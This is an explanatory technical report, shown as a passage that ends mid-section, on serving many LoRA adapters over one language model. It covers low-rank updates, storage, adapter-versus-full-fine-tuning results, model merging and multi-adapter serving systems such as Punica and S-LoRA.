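# Aligning one language model to many tasks with LoRA adapter libraries, multi-adapter serving and model merging

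## What is a library of per-task adapters, and what is it meant to replace?

A library of per-task adapters is a collection of small sets of trained weights for one language model. Each set adapts the model to one task, such as summarising medical notes or turning a question into a database query, without changing the model's original weights. The library is meant to replace keeping a separately fine-tuned model for every task, each as large as the original.

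Fine-tuning is the ordinary way to specialise a language model. A developer takes a base model, whose weights (the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs, also called parameters) were set by long training on general text, and trains it further on examples of one task. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so it produces a second model with as many weights as the first. This hardly matters with two or three tasks. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), whose paper *LoRA* introduced the technique behind most adapter libraries, called the extra copies an inconvenience for earlier, smaller models and a "critical deployment challenge" for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

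Training and running full copies of the model is a bigger part of that challenge than storing them on disk. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, cite a rule of thumb that training a full copy takes 16 GB of graphics processor (GPU) memory per billion parameters, or about 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. Running the copies requires further GPU capacity. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) point out in *Punica* that if one model needs k GPUs, then n models running independently would seem to need k × n.

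The number of tasks can be large. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, analysed a week of traffic from October 2025 at a firm they call Company X, which had over a thousand adapters in production. For one base model in one region, five adapters received more than 70% of the requests, and each of the others received well under 1%. A full model kept running constantly for each rarely used task would be idle most of the time.

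Some tasks don't need training. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers specialising the language model on Apple devices, recommends trying better prompts and tool calls first. Training is worth considering when prompts don't give the required accuracy or consistency, or when every call would need a long prompt full of examples.

### The low-rank update

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, arranged in a stack of layers. Each layer has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), which relate the words of a text to one another, and two or three feed-forward matrices, which process each position separately. Let W be one of these matrices, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where the change ΔW has as many entries as W.

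Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change a task requires is much simpler than its size suggests. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) therefore builds the change from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. Every row of BA is a combination of A's r rows, so the rank of BA is at most r. The developer chooses r, typically between 4 and 128, and trains r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

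W stays frozen during training. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. For an input x, the model computes Wx + BAx, where A compresses x to r numbers and B expands them to full width. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, α/r, which reduces the need to retune the training settings when r changes; the formula above treats that constant as part of BA. A LoRA adapter is the full set of these A and B pairs, one for each matrix the developer chooses to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. According to Li and colleagues, later work often leaves this choice to the user.

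Notation varies between papers. Chen and colleagues write the adapted weights as W + AB, as do Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) in *S-LoRA*, a paper on serving thousands of adapters at once. Both groups treat the input as a row vector and put it to the left of the weights, so the product is written AB instead of BA. In both conventions, A compresses the input and B expands the result.

### Storage for a 7-billion-parameter model

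For example, Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096, a feed-forward size of 11,008 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Those dimensions imply about 6.74 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a full copy takes about 13.5 GB.

A small adapter might, for example, add a pair of rank-8 matrices to each of the four attention matrices in each of 32 layers. Each pair has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters, so the whole adapter has about 8.4 million parameters and takes up 17 MB, roughly one eight-hundredth of the size of a full copy of the model.

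A larger adapter has rank 32 and covers every linear matrix in the layers. Each attention pair then has 262,144 parameters. Each of the three feed-forward matrices connects a width of 4,096 with a width of 11,008, so its pair has 32 × 15,104 = 483,328 parameters. The total is 2.5 million parameters per layer and about 80 million for the whole adapter, or 160 MB. The two adapters are 0.12% and 1.2% of the size of the base model, in line with the ranges that Chen and colleagues (0.1% to 1%) and Li and colleagues (1% to 2%) give. Apple also tells developers to expect about 160 MB per adapter, though for a different model.

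Storing a full copy of the model for each of 1,000 tasks would take 13.5 TB. One base model with 1,000 rank-8 adapters takes about 30 GB, a saving of about 445 times. With 1,000 rank-32 adapters it takes about 173 GB, a saving of about 78 times. In the rank-32 library, the adapters together take more space than the base model from the 85th task onwards, and from there the total storage depends mainly on the rank and on which matrices the developer adapts.

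Hu and colleagues made the same calculation for GPT-3 with a very small adapter, rank 4 on the query and value matrices alone. A hundred adapted models would take 354 GB instead of 35 TB. But a library is small only compared with full copies. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that 500 adapters for a 200-billion-parameter model, at about 2 GB each, would take up 1 TB of memory on any server that held them all.

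### Four arrangements

An organisation with N tasks and one base model has four main ways to handle them. It can keep a fully fine-tuned copy of the model for each task. It can keep one base model and N separate adapters, and apply the right adapter to each request. It can merge the N adapters (or N fully fine-tuned models) into one set of weights. Or it can train one model or one adapter on the combined data from all the tasks, which is called multi-task training. The storage figures below are for Llama 2 7B.

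| Arrangement | Weights in use for 1,000 tasks | What a request must specify | How to add a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| N full copies | 13.5 TB | which copy | fine-tune another full copy |
| One base model with N separate adapters | 30 GB (rank 8) to 173 GB (rank 32) | which adapter | train another adapter |
| One merged model | 13.5 GB | nothing | train another adapter and merge again |
| One model from multi-task training | 13.5 GB | nothing | enlarge the data pool and train again |

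The table covers storage and upkeep but not quality. A merged model for 1,000 tasks would take up 13.5 GB whether or not it did any of them well. That 13.5 GB also excludes the source adapters, which an organisation has to keep if it wants to drop or replace a task later.

A merged model and a multi-task model are the same size and take the same compute to run, but multi-task training requires a new training run with everyone's data in one place, while merging requires only the finished weights. Merging is therefore useful when the data are confidential or the adapters come from strangers. Keeping the adapters separate lets a developer retrain the one for contracts without touching the one for invoices, but the system then has to choose an adapter for each request before running the model.

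Separate adapters and merged models both depend on one particular W, because an adapter is a difference from that W and loses its meaning with any other. App developers using Apple's system model had to train a new adapter for each version of it. Apple has since dropped the feature. The guide lists version 26.0.0 of the toolkit as the last and as incompatible with the 27 releases of Apple's operating systems, and a reply in the developer-forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms that support for adapters ended there. An organisation that controls its own base model can keep running the old version for as long as it likes, but app developers on another company's platform cannot.

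### Fusing one adapter, merging several

The word "merge" has two uses in this literature, for operations with very different risks. Hu and colleagues use it for adding a single adapter's BA permanently into W, which this report calls fusing. Fusing doesn't change the model's behaviour, apart from rounding, because (W + BA)x equals Wx + BAx. It removes the small overhead of the second path and can be undone by subtracting BA. In the rest of this report, merging means combining the updates of several adapters or models into one set of weights.

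PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and similar methods, also uses "merging" for two different operations. `merge_and_unload` fuses one adapter into the base model, as a user learned in the forum thread *Help with merging LoRA weights back into base model*. `add_weighted_adapter`, which Hugging Face's *Model merging* documents, combines several adapters.

Fusing an adapter into the base model suits a task with heavy traffic. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest fusing the five busiest adapters at Company X and running each on its own servers. Fusing the whole library defeats its purpose, because every fused adapter is a full-size model. Sheng and colleagues note that the organisation then stores many copies of the base again and can no longer process requests for different tasks together.

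*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task vector, which researchers use to describe merging. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, over the whole model. Adding τ to the base weights reproduces the fine-tuned model, and adding a multiple λτ moves the weights part of the way there or past it. For a LoRA adapter, the task vector is the product BA in every adapted matrix and zero everywhere else.

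The simplest merge adds up the task vectors of all the tasks. With two adapters and λ = 1, an input x that belongs to task 1 produces

Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

With separate adapters, the same input would produce only Wx + B₁A₁x. The extra term, B₂A₂x, comes from training on a different task, and nothing in that training kept it small on task 1 inputs. Sometimes it is close to zero or points in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. When it lowers the score on task 1, the drop is called interference. Fusing a single adapter into the weights cannot cause interference because there is no second update.

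### How the two routes developed

In 2021, Hu and colleagues had already described this kind of library, with small modules that an operator could swap in and out of a shared model while it was running. They noted that once an operator has fused an adapter into W, it is not straightforward to process requests for different tasks in the same batch. Leaving the adapters unfused avoids this problem, but they recommended doing so only where response time was not critical.

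Merging has a separate origin. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace it to work from 2018 that averaged successive snapshots of one training run. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, March 2022) averaged the weights of models fine-tuned from the same starting point with different training settings. The best average reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, compared with 90.78% for the best of the individual models. All the models in that average had learned the same task, so interference between tasks could not arise.

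In December 2022, task arithmetic extended merging to models fine-tuned on different tasks. Ilharco and colleagues added the task vectors of eight image-classification tasks, and their best merged model averaged 91.2% of the specialised models' accuracy. Most later work reports this ratio as normalised performance, which is the merged model's score on a task divided by the score of the model fine-tuned for that task alone. The figure comes from fully fine-tuned image models, so it does not carry over directly to LoRA adapters on a language model.

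In late 2023, *Punica* and *S-LoRA* removed the obstacle to serving separate adapters by showing how to batch requests for different adapters over one copy of the base model. Serving separate adapters and merging are both now routine. Li and colleagues call LoRA the standard approach to fine-tuning large models, and Song and Zheng describe merging as a mainstream part of language-model development.

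### Two senses of alignment

"Aligning" a model to a task means getting it to do what its operator wants, such as choosing the right label, writing a query that runs, or producing a summary in the house format. Apple's guide lists adherence to "a specific style, format, or policy" among the reasons to train an adapter. The measure of success is a score on the task. Hu and colleagues, for example, tested LoRA on benchmarks for understanding language, summarising conversations and translating questions into SQL.

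Safety behaviour means that the model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones, whatever task it is doing. Measuring it requires separate benchmarks from those for task performance. A model can improve at its task while its safety behaviour gets worse, and most studies of adapters and merging report only task scores, which would not show the decline.

An ordinary metric can miss a large change in a model's behavior. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments. The share of its outputs that a classifier rated toxic rose from 4.8% to 57%, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary prose, rose only from 16.4 to 16.6. The researchers chose toxic data on purpose, to subtract the resulting task vector later, and GPT-2 had no trained habit of refusal to lose, so the result is weak evidence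 of how often a harmless task adapter does damage. It does explain why Apple, in its guide, asks developers to evaluate an adapter for safety as well as check that it meets its performance goals.

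## How close does a LoRA adapter come to a full fine-tune on a single task?

With a typical fine-tuning dataset and well-chosen settings, a LoRA adapter usually comes within a few percent of a full fine-tune. It falls behind when the dataset is too large for the adapter or when the developer adapts only the attention matrices. It may also fall behind when the model has to follow a long, branching procedure, though the evidence for this is less settled.

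Early results conflicted. Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained models on programming and mathematics and found that LoRA did substantially worse than full fine-tuning at the usual low ranks.

### Conditions for a match

The AI company Thinking Machines looked for the conditions behind these results in *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025). It fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one of instructions and one of worked reasoning, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. The researchers repeated each run at several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and compared the best runs. They judged supervised training by log loss, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, not by the quality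 of the model's answers.

High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning learned at almost the same pace. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then slowed down, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines attributes this to the adapter running out of capacity. Earlier work put the capacity of a neural network at about 2 bits per parameter, and language-model datasets usually have a loss of about 1 bit per token. By that estimate, the 8.4-million-parameter adapter described earlier could memorise about 17 million tokens, and the 80-million-parameter one about 160 million. The estimate is crude, because a model can learn a task without memorising its training data. Thinking Machines lists how much capacity supervised training needs as an open question.

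Which matrices an adapter modifies can matter more than how many parameters it has. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices has about as many parameters as a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices (0.25 and 0.24 billion), but the attention-only adapter did clearly worse. Adapting both sets of matrices did no better than adapting the feed-forward ones alone. One possible reason is that the layers with the most parameters most influence what a training step changes, so an adapter that leaves them out can't imitate full fine-tuning.

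Large training batches also hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and raising the rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so developers can usually avoid this problem.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a reward strengthens the good ones, needs much less capacity than supervised fine-tuning. On two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning to within experimental noise. Thinking Machines' explanation is that a supervised example provides information at every token, whereas an attempt at a problem provides only about one bit, which is whether the answer was right. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. Hugging Face repeated the rank-1 experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model for its own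 guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, and the training reward followed the same curve as with full fine-tuning.

### Small gaps and learning rates

In a larger set of comparisons on commercial tasks, full fine-tuning had a consistent but small lead. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used four datasets from customers of their employer, Baseten, and nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each run used 5,000 examples. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as rank-64 LoRA on validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the untuned model.

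Some of the larger gaps in other work may come from badly chosen learning rates. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), Alderete, Betageri and colleagues trained two 400-million-parameter models to label user prompts as safe or unsafe. When the models trained on the label alone at conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. They then searched for the best rate for each method on one of the models. LoRA rose to 84.4% and full fine-tuning fell to 84.1%, which counted as equivalent under a margin set in advance. Both conventional rates had been four times too high, which lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points but full fine-tuning's by only 0.2.

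An organisation with hundreds of adapters can't easily search for the best learning rate for each one. O'Neill and colleagues found that a single LoRA learning rate of 0.001 worked almost as well as tuning the rate separately for each of their models and datasets. That default doesn't suit every implementation. Alderete and colleagues' best rate was twenty times lower, probably in large part because they multiplied the adapter's update, BA, by a much larger constant.

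Tuning the learning rate probably matters more than choosing among LoRA variants. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), the methods tested on a 1-billion-parameter model differed by at most 1.67% in mathematics and 2.15% in programming across a range of ranks.

The output the model is trained to write also affects the gap. Alderete and colleagues used LoRA to train their second model to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict. Its accuracy rose by 4 points and matched full fine-tuning. A fixed sentence of the same length gave no gain, so the extra tokens alone did not cause the improvement. Part of the improvement may come from a poorly tuned baseline, because they had not searched learning rates for this model and the baseline gained 1.7 points when they halved its rate.

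### Lower loss but worse behaviour

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, report a far larger gap. They drew flowcharts for three kinds of service conversation, generated thousands of dialogues that followed them, and trained models on the dialogues without showing them the flowcharts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then played the customer and scored each conversation from 1 to 5. The scores for completing the procedure correctly were:

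| Procedure | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 steps, 3B model) | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support (14 steps, 8B model) | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims (55 steps, 8B model) | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

The LoRA models finished almost all their travel conversations, but they skipped decisions or stopped too early. A second judge, GPT-4.1, also preferred full fine-tuning in every comparison, though by smaller margins.

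Limited adapter capacity is unlikely to explain why LoRA fell short of full fine-tuning. Even at 2,000 tokens each, the 1,912 travel conversations would total less than 4 million tokens, and the smallest adapter had 13 million parameters. By Thinking Machines' rule, LoRA should have matched full fine-tuning on a dataset this small.

Dennis and colleagues argue that procedures require high-rank changes to the weights. They analysed the changes made by full fine-tuning and calculated that the best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43% to 51% of them, measured by squared size. But there might also be a lower-rank solution that full fine-tuning did not find. Full fine-tuning does not limit the rank of its updates, and Biderman and colleagues had already found that these updates have 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

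The training settings also make the comparison uncertain. Dennis and colleagues used one learning rate for every LoRA run and increased α in proportion to the rank, which cancelled the usual division by r, so higher-rank adapters took larger steps. That could explain why the travel score fell at rank 128, but not why it was already poor (2.50) at rank 16. They argue that a different learning rate would not have helped, because LoRA's loss on held-out conversations had already reached its minimum. But loss did not reliably predict performance in their experiment, where the rank-32 adapter reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89) and still handled the conversations worse.

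This last result also weakens the case for LoRA, because the supervised comparisons by Thinking Machines and Baseten rely on loss. O'Neill and colleagues found that loss reliably ranks task quality when the model, dataset and training recipe stay the same, but switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning changes the recipe. The evidence for parity is therefore strongest where researchers measured answers directly, as in the mathematics and prompt-labelling experiments. Developers should test an adapter on whole conversations before relying on it for multi-step ones.

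### What the model forgets

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new task doesn't use, which is called forgetting. Biderman and colleagues measured it with tests outside the training domain. After instruction tuning on code, a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on these tests and a rank-64 LoRA model scored 0.509. After instruction tuning on mathematics, a rank-256 LoRA model scored 0.567, barely better than the 0.559 for full fine-tuning. A higher rank lets an adapter learn more of the task but weakens LoRA's protection against forgetting.

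LoRA only partly protects a model against forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA training substantially reduced the model's performance in its source domain, and penalizing departures from the original weights recovered about 4 percentage points.

Two models with the same task score can also differ internally. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024) compared the main directions in which each weight matrix acts before and after training. Only the LoRA models had strong directions unlike any in the base model, which the researchers call intruder dimensions and link to forgetting. This doesn't contradict Biderman and colleagues' scores, because LoRA can forget less overall and still forget through a different mechanism.

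In a library of separate adapters, the forgetting caused by one adapter affects only the requests that use it. None of these comparisons measured whether the tuned models still refused harmful requests.

### Tuned adapters and prompted general models

An organisation can also skip training and prompt a large general model. *LoRA Land* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case for using adapters instead. The team worked at Predibase, which sells adapter serving. They trained 310 rank-8 adapters, one for each combination of 10 base models and 31 tasks. Tuning raised the average score from 0.301 to 0.688 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.661, and 224 of the 310 adapters beat it on their task.

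The paper's headline claim of a 10-point lead over GPT-4 is based on the best of the ten tuned models for each task. Those best scores average 0.756. The average adapter led by only 2.7 points. The prompts also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because they gave it a plain instruction and at most one example, whereas the adapters had trained on the expected form of answer. GPT-4 scored 0.014 at naming the topics of Reuters articles, which probably reflects the dataset's labels more than its grasp of the news. It clearly beat the best adapters in Python programming (0.829 against 0.433) and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (0.774 against 0.589).

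Tuned models still beat much newer models on some narrow tasks. One such task is relation extraction, which means identifying how two things mentioned in a text are related. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), the best tuned small models beat two frontier models, including GPT-5.4, on all seven general relation extraction datasets. The frontier models had no examples in their prompts, and GPT-5.4 ran at its default setting, without extra reasoning, so a more careful setup might narrow the gap.

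Elsewhere, the result depends on which model the LoRA-tuned model is compared with. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a LoRA-tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.812 at detecting anxiety in social media posts, above GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806) but below Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846).

A tuned model's lead can also disappear when the inputs change. All of Alderete and colleagues' classifiers beat the written verdicts of a prompted 8-billion-parameter model on test data from the same source as their training data. On a separate set of synthetic prompts, many of them disguised attacks, the classifiers scored 8 to 23 points lower than the larger model. They also flagged 27% to 66% of harmless but alarming-looking prompts as unsafe, while the larger model flagged 2% to 3%. Classifiers trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning both had these problems, and their smaller size may be part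 of the reason. An organisation that chooses adapters by their scores on data similar to their training data could miss this weakness.

### The size of an all-layer adapter

Adapters that cover every layer are larger than the attention-only ones that were common when the first adapter servers appeared. Hugging Face recommends rank 256 for supervised fine-tuning. At that rank, Thinking Machines counts 0.25 billion parameters for Llama 3.1 8B when only the attention matrices are adapted and 0.70 billion when all layers are. At 16 bits per parameter, these adapters take up 0.5 GB and 1.4 GB. A thousand all-layer adapters would take up 1.4 TB, only about eleven times less than a thousand full copies of the model.

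A lower rank is enough for many tasks. When O'Neill and colleagues trained adapters on 5,000 examples, performance stopped improving at about rank 64, and rank 32 was almost as good with an adapter half the size.

Adapters for mixture-of-experts models are harder to keep small. These models split each feed-forward layer into many parallel blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token, but an all-layer adapter needs a pair of matrices for every expert. O'Neill and colleagues' rank-64 adapter had 2.6 billion parameters on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 8.9 billion on an 80-billion-parameter one. The larger adapter takes up about 18 GB, more than a full copy of Llama 2 7B. Thinking Machines kept such adapters smaller by dividing the rank for each expert by the number of experts in use at once, which was eight for Qwen3. A task that suits reinforcement learning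 may need only a rank-1 adapter, which takes up about 6 MB for Llama 3.1 8B.

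## How does one server run thousands of adapters at once, and what slows it down?

One server can run thousands of adapters because all requests use the same base weights. Multiplying by those weights is the largest part of the calculation, and the server does it once for a whole batch. Only the small multiplication by the adapter weights differs between requests. The server keeps most adapters in main memory, which is larger and cheaper than GPU memory, and copies one to the GPU when a request needs it. It slows down when requests wait for adapters to load, when large and small adapters share a batch, when the adapters in use don't fit in GPU memory, and when one batch contains very many different adapters.

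### Prefill, decoding and batches

A language model answers a request in two phases. In the prefill phase, it processes the whole prompt in one pass and produces the first token of the answer. In the decoding phase, it produces one more token per pass. Each pass needs two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. The server stores these vectors in a KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. For Llama 2 7B at 16 bits, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token.

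One request is enough to keep a GPU busy during prefill, but not during decoding. To produce a single token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, but it does very little arithmetic with them. If it processes several requests in the same pass, it reads the weights only once for all of them. Chen and colleagues found that, for short texts, going from 1 request to 32 lengthened a decoding step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds (ms), which raises the output from about 90 to about 2,500 tokens per second. The gain is smaller for longer texts, where the step went from 17 to 34 ms, because the GPU also has to read a separate KV cache for each request.

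Requests arrive and finish at different times, so modern servers use continuous batching. After every decoding step, the server removes finished requests from the batch and adds waiting ones.

### A mixed batch in one layer

Suppose a batch contains three requests, two for a medical-notes adapter (B₁ and A₁) and one for a database-query adapter (B₂ and A₂). When the batch reaches a weight matrix W, each request contributes one input vector, and the server has to compute:

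y₁ = Wx₁ + B₁A₁x₁

y₂ = Wx₂ + B₁A₁x₂

y₃ = Wx₃ + B₂A₂x₃

The server puts the three inputs side by side and multiplies them by W in one operation. It then runs a gather kernel, a GPU program that looks up the right adapter for each request. The kernel multiplies each input by its adapter's A (the shrink step) and then by its B (the expand step). The server adds each result to that input's product with W and passes on the three outputs.

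Applying an adapter takes little arithmetic. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter adds 0.4% to the multiplications per token, and a rank-64 adapter adds about 3%. But standard GPU routines are built for a few large matrix multiplications, and a mixed batch needs many small ones with different matrices. Punica, a system by Chen and colleagues, uses a kernel that groups requests by adapter and processes all the groups together. If every request uses a different adapter, the kernel's running time depends almost entirely on how fast the GPU can read the adapters' weights.

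In tests with Llama 2 models, Punica had 12 times the throughput of existing serving systems and added 2 ms of latency per token. The existing systems could batch requests only if they were for the same model. Punica can put any request in any batch, so it sends each new one to the busiest GPU that still has room. The least busy GPUs gradually empty, and the operator can switch them off or use them for something else.

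Fusing an adapter into the base weights prevents this kind of batching, because the GPU then holds W + B₁A₁ instead of the W that all requests could share. The operator must either keep a fused copy of the model for each adapter or have the server subtract one adapter and add another between batches.

Sheng and colleagues compared this swapping with separate adapter products on a 24 GB GPU. Fusing was faster with a single adapter, because the server did it once and then had no extra work, but swapping was slower with more than two adapters, because the GPU was underused during each switch. A later system, dLoRA, alternates between the two modes as traffic changes. According to Jaiswal and colleagues, it also moves requests and adapters between copies of the base model.

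### How S-LoRA manages memory

Punica made mixed batches fast, and Sheng and colleagues' S-LoRA, which appeared at about the same time, made it possible to serve very large libraries. S-LoRA keeps all adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs, so main memory limits the size of the library. In one test, S-LoRA served 2,000 adapters of ranks 8 to 64 for Llama-7B on an 80 GB GPU. If those adapters cover the four attention matrices, which Sheng and colleagues describe as typical, they take up about 126 GB, more than the GPU could hold.

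Adapters and KV caches share the GPU memory not used by the base weights. They vary in size, and the server allocates and frees memory for them as requests arrive and finish. If the server gave each one a contiguous block, the free space would soon be split into gaps too small to use.

S-LoRA avoids this with unified paging. It divides the free memory into pages that each hold one vector of the model's hidden size (4,096 numbers for Llama-7B). In each layer, a sequence of S tokens takes S pages for its keys and S for its values, and an A or B matrix of rank r takes r pages. A rank-8 adapter on the four attention matrices has eight such matrices per layer, so it takes 64 pages per layer, the same as the keys and values of 32 tokens. Both can use any free pages in the pool.

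To shorten the wait for adapters, S-LoRA checks which requests are next in the queue while the current batch is decoding, and copies their adapters in advance.

S-LoRA also uses new kernels that handle adapters of different ranks without padding and read their weights from scattered pages. Ordinary batched multiplication requires matrices of equal size, so a server using it would have to pad small adapters with zeros up to the largest rank. One S-LoRA kernel handles prefill, where a request contributes many tokens at once, and another handles decoding, where it contributes one.

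A model too large for one GPU needs tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix across several GPUs and combines their partial results. S-LoRA splits the adapters to match. The GPUs exchange the adapters' short vectors of r numbers, where r is the adapter's rank, and combine the full-width adapter outputs in the same exchange as the base model's outputs. For N GPUs, T tokens and hidden size h, the base model's attention layer requires communicating 2(N − 1)Th/N numbers, and the adapters add 5(N − 1)Tr/N. The adapters therefore increase communication by a fraction 5r/(2h), or about 2% for rank-64 adapters on a model with a hidden size of 8,192.

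### Throughput with 2,000 adapters

Sheng and colleagues compared S-LoRA with two alternatives on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. The first ran several fused copies of the model on the GPU, each in its own process of vLLM, a widely used open-source server for language models. The second used Hugging Face's PEFT library and switched adapters between batches. The table gives requests per second.

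| Base model and adapter ranks | Number of adapters | S-LoRA | Fused copies | PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, rank 8 | 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| Llama-7B, rank 8 | 100 | 7.99 | out of memory | 0.25 |
| Llama-7B, rank 8 | 2,000 | 7.61 | out of memory | not tested |
| Llama-7B, ranks 8 to 64 | 5 | 7.48 | 2.04 | 0.74 |
| Llama-7B, ranks 8 to 64 | 2,000 | 6.71 | out of memory | not tested |
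| Llama-13B, ranks 16 to 64 | 2 | 4.49 | 3.83 | 0.54 |

S-LoRA's throughput fell by about 5% at rank 8 and 10% with mixed ranks when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000. It had levelled off by 1,000 adapters, with 7.64 requests per second at rank 8 and 6.69 for mixed ranks. It levels off because the extra work depends on how many different adapters are in the current batch, and GPU memory limits the batch size. Once a typical batch has about as many different adapters as it can hold, adding more to the library changes throughput little.

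The fused copies did badly partly because five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 67 GB, leaving little room for KV caches. With two copies of the 13-billion-parameter model, the gap was much smaller. An organisation with two heavily used tasks would gain far less from S-LoRA than one with hundreds of rarely used tasks.

For these tests, Sheng and colleagues generated five-minute streams of artificial requests, with random lengths and some adapters requested more often than others. They also used a trace of requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, and treated each of its roughly 26 models as an adapter. The results followed the same pattern, but a trace that small can't show how a library of thousands behaves under real demand. Many libraries are closer in size to that trace than to 2,000 adapters. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, hosted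 25 of their LoRA Land adapters on one A100.

The response-time target was also loose. Sheng and colleagues counted a request as on time if its first token arrived within 6 seconds. Much of the later work is about keeping large libraries fast enough to meet stricter targets.

### Waiting for an adapter to load

When a request's adapter isn't on the GPU, the request has a cold start, meaning the server must copy the adapter from main memory before it can finish the prefill. Chen and colleagues considered this delay minor. In their setup, copying an adapter took about 2 ms and a decoding step took about 30 ms, so the server could copy the adapter in the background and add the request to the batch at the next step.

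Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *CaraServe*, found longer delays from cold starts. They served 512 rank-64 adapters from one Llama 2 7B model, with each adapter's popularity based on a trace of cloud-computing traffic. Cold starts took up 10% of the average request's total time at 3 requests per second, and 20% at 9. The share rose with traffic because, in servers that pause decoding to admit a new request, each load delays every request already in the batch. A request with a long answer may be delayed this way many times.

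A rank-64 adapter on the query, key and value matrices takes about 100 MB, as much as the KV cache for 200 tokens, so keeping every adapter on the GPU to avoid loading delays would take a lot of memory. While an adapter loads, CaraServe starts the prefill on the GPU with the base weights, computes the adapter's part on the server's CPUs, and adds the two results at every layer. Once the adapter has loaded, the GPU computes both parts.

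In this arrangement, the two processors have to exchange data dozens of times per pass, so a straightforward version could increase response times by 79%. The optimised version served requests up to 1.4 times faster on average than S-LoRA. The team published a later version as *Toppings* (2025), and *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports an improvement of up to 1.7 times for it.

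Chameleon, another system from 2025, avoids some cold starts by keeping popular adapters in otherwise idle GPU memory. It also takes adapters into account when it schedules requests. The caching should work well when demand is as uneven as at Company X, where five adapters received most of the traffic, but it can't help much with an adapter that receives one request an hour.

Switching adapters in the middle of a long conversation can delay the first token beyond the time it takes to load the weights. The server usually can't reuse the existing KV cache, because an adapter on the key or value matrices would have produced different keys and values, so it has to prefill the whole conversation again. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) tests a variant of LoRA that can reuse the earlier cache. An organisation that wants to reuse the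 cache when it switches adapters has to choose such a variant before training, because an ordinary adapter doesn't offer the same benefit.

### Mixed ranks and many machines

A small adapter can become slower when it shares a GPU with a large one. Jaiswal and colleagues served rank-8 and rank-128 adapters together from one Llama 7B model. The rank-8 adapter's 95th-percentile time to first token was 84% longer than on a server that handled the same number of requests for rank-8 adapters alone.

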